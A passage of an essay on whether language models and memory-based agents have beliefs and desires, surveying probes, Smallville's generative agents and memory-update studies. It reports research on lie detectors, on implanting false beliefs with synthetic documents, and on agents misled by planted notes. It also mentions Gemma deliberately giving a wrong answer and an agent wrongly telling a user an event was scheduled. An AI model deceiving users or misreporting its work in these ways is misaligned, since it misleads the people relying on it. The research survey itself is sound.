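| Uniformity | One way of decoding it works for cities, numbers and other subjects | None directly |
| Use | The model relies on it in working out what to write | Guiding action |

They illustrate use with a prompt about choosing an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple when leaving the house in the rain. Suppose researchers find the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and push it towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state.

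Accuracy is an odd condition for belief, since people can have many false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that requiring *reasonable* beliefs might be more appealing philosophically, but reasonableness is harder to test, and they want beliefs to help explain why the models perform so well. Uniformity also makes beliefs easier to investigate, but a model that tracked the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another might still have beliefs about both. Accuracy and uniformity are therefore more useful for finding beliefs than for defining them.

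### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers proposes a program that would list a machine's beliefs, goals and other such attitudes as they change. For a machine playing chess, the program might list the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, a new goal of making that move, and then the move.

A list of the concepts active in the machine would not be enough to show what it believes or wants. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the machine may be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. Even a complete proposition about a war wouldn't show whether the machine treated the war as something that had happened or something to bring about. A language model lacks the robot's two labelled stores, which mark this difference.

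Chalmers takes the idea from Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man, Karl, and working out from these what Karl believes and desires. Nobody knows that much about a person's brain, but engineers can inspect every weight and activation in a language model. They still lack a complete theory of what gives these states their content. Chalmers expects such a theory to draw on both what a state correlates with and what it later does.

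Current methods produce only fragments of a log. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a second network to represent the activations of their model Claude 3 Sonnet using 34 million units, of which only about a hundred are active at once. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But the unit represents only the bridge, without any claim about it. Models that write out their reasoning produce whole sentences, but these often misdescribe what led to the answer.

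Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether AI has a mind by letting the log of a model's attitudes include *generalised* attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. We could learn a great deal from a complete log about what a model was going to do, but someone who denies that thermostats have beliefs could still accept everything in it.

### Looking for truth in the activations

Much of the evidence comes from *probes*, small programs separate from the model that learn to work out a fact from some of the model's activations, without seeing the text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on Llama 2 models. A probe could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name, and a date from the activations for a historical figure or a work of art. The activations contained this information in a simple form, but that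 alone doesn't show that the models used it.

A study of a network trained to play the board game Othello came closer to showing that a model uses the information probes find in it. Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to read from the network's activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations to represent a white piece on one square instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. As Chalmers says, this makes a stronger case that the network has an attitude to the position. The state varies with the board and guides the moves, much as the robot's record varies with the bottle and guides the arm. But Othello has only 64 squares, and the researchers knew what was on each of them.

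A state that marks sentences on any subject as true or false has been harder to find. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on the model LLaMA 30b, testing each probe on a topic left out of its training. Accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capital cities, though the capitals overlapped with other training data.

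They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that was 83% accurate on scientific facts was only 41% accurate on the negated versions, which is worse than chance. A probe unaffected by "not" would have scored about 17%, so this one may have been responding partly to the negation and partly to something that happened to correlate with truth in the original sentences. Training on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy to 53%, and the best result from any layer was 60%.

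Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels. Their probe gives a number between 0 and 1 to a sentence, p⁺, and to its negation, p⁻. Training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises numbers that don't add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on simple sentences, the penalty was low but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. For the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it. A probe that gives 0.97 to every plain sentence and 0.03 to every negated one has a penalty of only 0.0009, even though it doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones. So the second method produced probes that were coherent in this narrow sense but inaccurate, whereas the first method's were fairly accurate but not coherent.

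Later researchers looked for internal states that still track truth when statements are negated. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones, and used interventions to test whether the model relied on them. But the direction for plain statements about cities could differ from the one for negated statements, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad identify three flawed assumptions behind existing methods and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

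For *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models built to have hidden beliefs, which were visible in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. A method that read this reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the models had been chosen for having readable beliefs. Every method based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

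This is stronger evidence that the probes are faulty than that language models lack beliefs. A model could keep track of what is true in a way that no existing probe detects, but the probes can't yet be used to show that it does.

### Teaching a model something false

Another approach is to give a model a false belief and see what changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: stating the claim in a persuasive prompt, editing the weights directly, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

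Besides testing whether the model could repeat the claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompted models and document-trained models both tended to use the false temperature in tasks like these, while directly edited models did poorly. This is good evidence for two parts of the belief role, inference and guiding action.

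Slocum and colleagues challenged models that had learned a claim either from a prompt or from training on documents. They told a model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage, or had another model argue with it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while document-trained models mostly kept it unless it was as implausible as gravity following an inverse cube law. Having a document-trained model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

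If a model keeps defending a claim when challenged, the documents did more than give it a line to recite, but this is still an ambiguous sign of belief. A believer should also be able to change its mind for good reasons, and a model that still defends 450°F after being told the right temperature is responding badly to evidence. The experiment is a better test of how firmly the model holds a claim than of whether it can revise that claim rationally.

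In the gravity example, the trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. People can be inconsistent in the same way. Schwitzgebel would probably call this a borderline case of belief.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes to examine the models' internal states. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, whether they came from prompts or documents. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to tell them apart across subjects. These probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the claims they caught, since the probes may have detected traces of the invented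 documents' unusual style.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make prompting work as well as training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, each document starting with a tag that stated its fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, and asked questions such as how high Canada's capital is. They measured how often the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

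The model still abandoned the new facts more easily when challenged than facts it had learned from their own documents. When the original model processed a false fact in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in its activations. In the trained model, they were no more prominent than for a true fact. This suggests the trained model wasn't merely hiding its disagreement, though Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the fact. They also rewarded one version for never mentioning the tag, which may have taught it only not to mention the source.

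All these experiments change the model before anybody talks to it, and the weights then stay the same during a conversation. If a user convinces the model that a bottle has fallen, only the activations change, and the next conversation starts without that information unless somebody has added a separate memory. So the weights may hold something like a person's general knowledge, but they can't hold up-to-date beliefs about the model's surroundings.

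### Whose belief is it?

Language models readily play characters. A model playing a flat-earther will deny that the earth is round, but this doesn't show that it has changed its mind. On the *role-play* reading, we should treat a model's assertions like an actor's lines, even those it makes as a helpful assistant. Actors have their own beliefs offstage, but it isn't obvious that a language model has any beliefs apart from those of the characters it plays.

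Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that whether a model sticks to an identity it has been given depends heavily on the prompt. They told Google's Gemini that it was a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture, as if writing a story. In scenarios like this, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always made it say that it was Gemini. But when a prompt simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get it to admit that it wasn't. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

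Smith and colleagues think that the plain statement may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a few words can overturn a belief that should be among the model's most secure, and such beliefs are much less stable than a person's. But the contrast with pretending is evidence against the simplest role-play interpretation, because it suggests that the model treats some false statements as fiction and others as fact. The robot makes the same distinction when its program keeps a supposition out of the belief store.

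If a model had an internal state that still tracked the truth while its character said something false, we could attribute the belief to the model and the assertion to the character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for such a state by testing eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating right from wrong answers given by the same character. The models may have no such state while playing a character, or the probes may have been measuring the wrong thing.

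In a talk called *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk instead to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, each a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. On that view, the Qwen character and the ordinary Gemini assistant can disagree without either being inconsistent. But the weights would then be more like a stock of knowledge that many short-lived believers share than like one believer's memory.

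### Choices between outcomes

There is less evidence about desires. Probes need examples with known answers. Researchers can check whether there is a black piece on a square, but they have no independent list of what a model wants, so they have mostly asked models to choose between options.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models many pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. To each outcome they fitted a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

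Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. More capable models fitted this pattern better. They were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, and the value they put on a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results.

We can infer the strengths of desires from choices only if the choices are fairly consistent, so this finding supports one part of the desire role. But the method produces some of the consistency. Models often favour whichever option comes first, and Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. A model that always picked the first option would be scored as indifferent between the outcomes, although it may have no view about them.

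Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested leading models' cultural preferences in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) and found that the answers varied a good deal with the format of the question. Both findings could be right, since answers that shift with the wording can still be orderly on average. But if rewording a question reverses a choice, the choice is weak evidence of a desire for the outcome, because a desire should depend on the outcome and not on how it is described.

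How the model was trained may matter too. By Butlin's standard, learning to predict existing text gives a model a function but not goals, because its predictions don't affect which text comes next. Most chatbots then go through reinforcement learning, in which people or other models score their answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This could give a model goals, though not necessarily the goal of getting high scores.

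Smith and colleagues point out that we usually work out an animal's beliefs by assuming that it wants food, safety or a mate. With a language model, we are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires. In one test, a user told Google's Gemma that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter, then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. It may have wanted to mislead the user but been unable to hide its intention. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma was caught between refusing to help and obeying the instruction to give a single letter.

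We can compare what a person says with what they do next. A model that only converses produces nothing but text, so there are no separate actions to compare with its words. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that write and run software, because such a model's actions can contradict its statements.

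## Agents that keep their memories and goals in text

A *language agent* is a program that uses a language model to choose actions. It stores observations and goals, usually as ordinary sentences, and puts some of them into the model's prompt at each step. The program then carries out the action described in the model's answer. An engineer may not be able to find a belief about New Orleans in a model's weights, but she can open an agent's files and read "Isabella is planning a party", much as she could read the bottle robot's record of bottle 3.

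Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built the first well-studied agents of this kind for *Generative Agents*. They put 25 agents in Smallville, a simulated village that looks like a simple video game, and ran them all on the same model, gpt3.5-turbo. Park and colleagues describe the agents as if they were people, but say this is shorthand and doesn't imply "genuine agency".

### How the agents remember and plan

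Each agent began with a paragraph about its job, habits and acquaintances. The program split this into sentences and entered them in a list called the *memory stream*. As the agent moved around, the village's server sent it descriptions of whatever was in view, such as "the refrigerator is empty", and the program added these to the stream. If a user set the state of Isabella's stove to "burning", Isabella turned it off. Each agent also had a map of the places it had seen. Like the robot's records when its camera turned away, the map of a place could be out of date until the agent returned there.

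The stream soon became too long for a prompt, so the program gave every memory a score:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set the weights for recency, importance and relevance to 1. Recency starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for each hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. The model rates importance from 1, for something like brushing one's teeth, to 10, for something like a break-up. Relevance measures how similar the memory's text is to a description of the current situation. The program rescales each score to between 0 and 1 before adding them.

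Suppose a friend asks Isabella about decorations for her party. Across all her memories, recency ranges from 0.786 (48 hours ago) to 1, importance from 1 to 9, and relevance from 0.1 to 0.9. Two of her memories would score as follows, with rescaled values after the arrows.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Isabella and Maria are discussing a Valentine's Day party" (24 hours ago) | 0.887 → 0.47 | 7 → 0.75 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 2.02 |
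| "The refrigerator is empty" (1 hour ago) | 0.995 → 0.98 | 1 → 0 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 1.08 |

The memories with the highest scores go into the prompt until it is full. This is a practical way to find the right record, but it depends heavily on similar wording, so it could easily miss a memory that the table was waxed this morning when the question is how to pick up a bottle.

The program also draws conclusions from the records, a process Park and colleagues call *reflection*. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, it shows the model the latest 100 records and asks what questions the model could answer from them. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and asks the model for general conclusions, with the supporting records cited by number. The program adds these conclusions to the stream. When a user asked Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour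 with, Klaus without reflection chose Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed in his dorm, while Klaus with reflection chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

The model plans the agent's day by outlining it in five to eight parts, then dividing these into stretches of an hour and finally of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, an agent named Klaus had lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. The plans stay in the memory stream and serve some of the same functions as intentions in belief-desire-intention programs.

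### The Valentine's Day party

Park and colleagues gave Isabella the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at her café, and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. They scripted nothing else about the party. Over two simulated days, Isabella invited friends and customers, Maria helped her decorate, and Maria asked Klaus to come along. Twelve other agents heard about the party, and the researchers found the conversation in which each one heard about it. Five of the twelve came. Three said they had other commitments, including a painter who was busy with a show. The remaining four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

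The researchers tested what each kind of memory contributed by interviewing agents with some kinds switched off. A hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were, and the researchers converted the rankings into ratings like those used in chess.

| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Agent with its full memory | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
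| People writing in the agent's voice | 22.95 |
| Agent without any of its memories | 21.21 |

The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Believable answers don't show that an agent believes anything, as Block's lookup machine illustrates. But removing the memories changed the answers, so the stored sentences had an effect.

### Agents in 2025 and 2026

Most agents still keep their memories in text. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a user's birthday is hard to find or delete once it is in a model's weights, and that each new fact requires more training. According to *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), a stored memory affects an agent's behaviour when the program retrieves it, without any change to the weights.

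*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with four kinds of memory: the conversation so far, a file of notes the agent wrote for itself, a few retrieved notes, and *skills*, which are short programs the agent has saved for reuse. The agents acted by calling *tools*. A calendar tool, for instance, comes with a description and a list of the details it needs, such as a title and a start time. Another tool lets the agent check the calendar's current contents. Agents that use websites often receive each page as an *accessibility tree*, a text outline of its buttons, links and boxes. Other agents can take in images, and some researchers have connected such models to robots.

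### The case for beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that Park's agents already have beliefs and desires. They think the best candidate for an agent's belief that P is a sentence in its memory stream that means P, and the best candidate for its desire that P is a sentence of the form "You desire that P".

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then apply the main theories of belief to these agents. For Stalnaker, beliefs and desires are dispositions to act, and Isabella's many conversations look like a disposition to bring about a successful party. For Dennett, the goal of a party is the pattern that makes sense of those conversations. Fodor requires states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of common-sense psychology. The stored sentences seem to qualify, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that the agents' language of thought is English.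 Lewis's method gives the same result even more directly, because designers built these agents to follow the platitudes of common-sense psychology. They allow an exception for psychofunctionalism, since the agents' inner workings are very different from ours. They also argue that, on leading theories of welfare, such an agent's life can go well or badly, for instance by having its desires satisfied or frustrated. They therefore urge great caution in how we treat these agents.

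Desire needs more explanation than belief because Park's agents keep everything in one stream, whereas the bottle robot kept its goal in a separate store. "Eddy wants to spend more time on his composition" could therefore be only a belief about what Eddy wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, say that a stored sentence counts as a belief or a desire because of the role the program gives it. They also describe a version of the agents with one module for beliefs and another for desires and plans. In the original version, the sentence about Eddy works as a desire because the model sets aside time for composing when asked to plan his day.

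McDermott's renaming test shows how such an agent differs from the robot. Renaming the robot's stores G1 and G2 did not change what it did. If somebody replaced "wants" with "G1073" throughout Eddy's memories, the model would probably stop giving him time to compose. The word itself affects what the agent does, because the model learned from its training text how people who want something tend to behave.

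### Changing what an agent has on record

When someone learns that a bottle has fallen, the news affects what she infers, says and does. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of models and agents. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier one is out of date. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers asked the system directly whether the user still cycled to work. They also asked it for a bicycle maintenance plan, "since the user rides a bike every day". Finally, without mentioning the bicycle or the leg, they asked for help planning the week's commute.

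The table gives the percentage of good answers from two systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, had the whole conversation history in its prompt. CUPMem is the researchers' own memory program. When new information arrives, it looks for any old entries affected and marks them as stale.

| System and type of change | Direct question | False premise | Practical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
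| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact (a new city) | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on effect (the broken leg) | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| CUPMem, same fact | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| CUPMem, knock-on effect | 89% | 75% | 43% |

Gemini averaged 55%, the best of any existing system in the test. CUPMem averaged 68% using GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model that scored only 9% by itself.

Obedience may partly explain the low scores for false premises. An assistant might know about the broken leg and still write the maintenance plan because the user asked for one. But obedience doesn't explain why both systems did worse at practical advice than at direct questions, since nothing in the request for advice suggested the old routine. An agent that says the user no longer cycles and then recommends cycling has something less unified than an ordinary belief.

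Some of the trouble comes from how programs manage their records. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, another memory program. On the direct questions, it retrieved the new information 78% of the time but still answered wrongly in 56% of those cases. When a new remark made an old entry obsolete, LightMem found the old entry 61% of the time but flagged only 3% of those entries for updating. The robot had the same fault when "bottle 3 is leaking" stayed in its store after the bottle was upright. CUPMem's results suggest that engineers can correct much of this, though less of it when the program has to act.

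A model's statements and actions also don't always change together. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. After the debates, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 55% of cases and its action in a related task in 41%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position in 25% and its action in 40%. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an agent had a memory that the user liked a model called Atlas, and new evidence that a rival, Boreal, was better for financial reports. The agent acknowledged Boreal's advantage but recommended Atlas.

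People are inconsistent in these ways too, and nobody concludes that they lack beliefs. Helton's condition, that a believer must be *able* to update rationally, is therefore a fairer test than perfect consistency. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on it. In one of their tests, an agent scheduled a meeting by listing the participants under "attendees". The calendar service then renamed that field "guests" and silently ignored the old name. The tool's description now listed "guests", but the agent wrote "attendees" again and told the user that the event was scheduled. Even when the tool's description gave the correct field names, as it did here, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded only 49% of the time.

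When agents used the old form and then looked at what the service had stored, they corrected the error in 94 of 97 runs. But three of the six models never looked, even with complete documentation available. Past success had made the agents stop checking, which Xu and colleagues compare with the *Einstellung* effect, in which people keep using a method that has worked before and overlook a better one.

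### When a record contradicts what the model learned

An agent draws on both its files and what its model learned in training. The records of Yuriko, one of the Smallville agents, included a neighbour called Adam Smith. When an interviewer asked about him, Yuriko said that he had written *Wealth of Nations*, which is by an eighteenth-century economist of the same name whom the model had learned about in training.

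*TASK Memory* (2026) points out that when the two sources disagree, agents with text memories leave the model to decide between them. Sometimes the model readily follows the record. Xu and colleagues tested agents on two services, one that numbered the months from 1 and one that numbered them from 0, with documentation that didn't say which. Agents new to the task got it right every time when January was 1, but only 40% of the time when it was 0, presumably because 1 is the more common convention. Agents whose history included an earlier task that stated the right convention always succeeded. But if the service had changed since that task, every agent's first attempt followed the old convention.

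A misleading record can also make an agent fail at tasks it could otherwise complete. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents a short note of advice that was plausible but wrong for the task. They selected 77 tasks in which memory affected the outcome. Depending on the model, agents followed the note at the first step in 63% to 72% of cases. On the tasks where it followed the note at the first step, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate was 49% without the note and 24% with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 46% to 28%. The weakest model's rate fell by only two percentage points, but it succeeded in fewer than a quarter of these tasks even without the note.

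Not every record has this much influence. *Task Matters* (2025) found that all the models it tested did worse when a task required answers that contradicted what they had learned in training. On questions that called only for trained knowledge, the models relied on that knowledge more when the passage they were given was less plausible. People treat written notes in much the same way. Someone who reads that a meeting has moved to Thursday will usually believe it, but they won't believe a note that says Paris is in Italy.

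This suggests a correction to the argument from Smallville. A sentence in the memory stream can't be a belief just because it is there, since the program may never retrieve it, or it may not affect the model's output. Tom, for example, had a record of being told about Isabella's party. In his interview, the program retrieved only his plan to discuss the election at the party, and he said he would do so "if one is happening". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can accept this, because they already say that the sentence must come with the right dispositions, but it means that nobody can list an agent's beliefs just by reading its files.

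A model may accept a record as true or only go along with it, and it would help to know which. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses 200 questions, such as what the capital of France is. Each comes with a correct memory, a wrong one or none, and the researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that tracks its reliance on memory. *MemTrapBench* (2026) compares answers with and without a planted memory in 1,050 cases, and distinguishes memories that change what a model treats as true from those that only entrench a habit. In one puzzle, a model with no memory found that 8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!) = 24, using the fact that 0! is 1. With a misleading history, it missed the factorial. This mistake doesn't require a false belief, since the model may not have considered factorials.

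### Notes for an actor

A sceptic may say that the sentences in Isabella's file are only instructions to a model that is playing Isabella. The prompts support this reading, since they contain a character's name, age and traits, and an instruction to continue the character's plan for the day. The role-play reading therefore seems to fit Smallville even more naturally than it fits plain models.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a similar case, in which a novelist gives her characters definite beliefs and desires and works out at each stage what they would do. The characters seem to have states with the right roles, yet nobody thinks they believe anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that this is because the characters are like marionettes. Everything a marionette does has an explanation that involves the puppeteer's thoughts about what it is doing. If something has beliefs of its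 own, it must be possible to explain what it does without appealing to anyone else's thoughts about what it is doing.

Whether Isabella meets this condition depends on whether the bare model has thoughts. If it has none, there is no puppeteer. But if it has beliefs about what Isabella will do next, and these explain what she does, she seems to count as a marionette under this condition. Goldstein and Levinstein's case for representations in language models makes the second possibility harder to dismiss.

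*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) asked models to predict how various people would behave in a game about trusting others with money, and then to play those people. The predictions didn't consistently match the play. This is a little evidence against the idea that models work like puppeteers, first deciding what a character will do and then making the character do it. It also gives some reason to doubt that a model's stated beliefs are a good guide to its actions.

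The model's own habits do affect how the characters behave in Smallville. Isabella agreed to almost every suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, although neither matched her interests. She later said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues think this may be because training had made the model polite and cooperative. An actor's own manner can affect how they play a part in the same way. But people's temperaments also affect what they come to want, so we can't tell from this example whether the model is only playing a part or Isabella has desires of her own.

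The objection is weaker for agents that have no character to play. An agent that manages a calendar is doing the job, not pretending to be someone who does it, and if it enters the guests in the wrong field, they won't be invited to a real event. Even an actor playing a waiter needs real beliefs about who ordered what if he has to bring real customers their dinner.

A separate difficulty is that some of the sentences are instructions. The notes that Chen and colleagues used were lists of things to do and not to do, and an agent could follow them without believing anything about the website. A record such as "Klaus is writing a research paper" is not an instruction. It can support the conclusion that Klaus cares about research, which can later help explain why he would enjoy Maria's company. Cummins required a belief to be available as a premise in this way, and many of the records in the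 memory stream meet that requirement.

### Which part of the agent believes?

If Isabella's file contains a belief about the party, it isn't obvious whether that belief belongs to the model, the file, or the whole system that includes both.

The model is a poor candidate for the holder of beliefs like this one. All 25 agents ran on the same model, but by the end of the simulation Klaus knew about the party and Tamara did not, because their files differed. If the model were the believer, it would both know and not know about the party. The files can't be the believer either, because they do nothing unless a program reads them.

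That leaves the whole system as the thing that has the beliefs and desires, which is Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view. They compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex because it does most of the reasoning, while the files hold what it reasons about. In their later paper, they add that it wouldn't matter if several models shared this work or if hand-written code did some of it. Their view resembles the systems reply to Searle but is easier to defend, because the whole system does things that neither the model nor the files could do alone, such as keeping an appointment made yesterday.

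The arrangement also resembles Otto and his notebook, with the model in Otto's place. Otto already had beliefs, but whether the model has any is disputed. The model does, however, have a great deal of general information and can draw conclusions from what it reads.

The boundary of the system can shift. Suppose an engineer keeps Isabella's files but replaces the model with a newer one. The new agent would still have the party on record, but it might refuse the Shakespeare reading and know different things about Adam Smith. We could call it the same believer with a new temperament or a new believer with Isabella's records, and neither description seems mandatory. *RPMem* (2026) treats the change of model as a practical problem and proposes a memory that is separate from any particular model and is translated into extra weights for whichever one is in use.

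Information can also move from the files into the model. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained memories of a user into a model's weights. If the new weights did everything the stored sentence had done, a functionalist would say the agent had the same belief, realised in weights instead of text. In practice the two didn't quite match. The trained memory handled recent material well, but it lost facts as they aged and couldn't detect when a fact had never been recorded, so the researchers had the agent check its answers against a text store.

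These cases make it hard to count believers, or to say exactly when one has replaced another. They are less of a problem for the claim that an agent believes something at a particular time. We can say Klaus knew about the party because a stored sentence, a program and a model together led him to say so and to turn up at five o'clock, even if we have no rule for deciding whether he would survive an upgrade.
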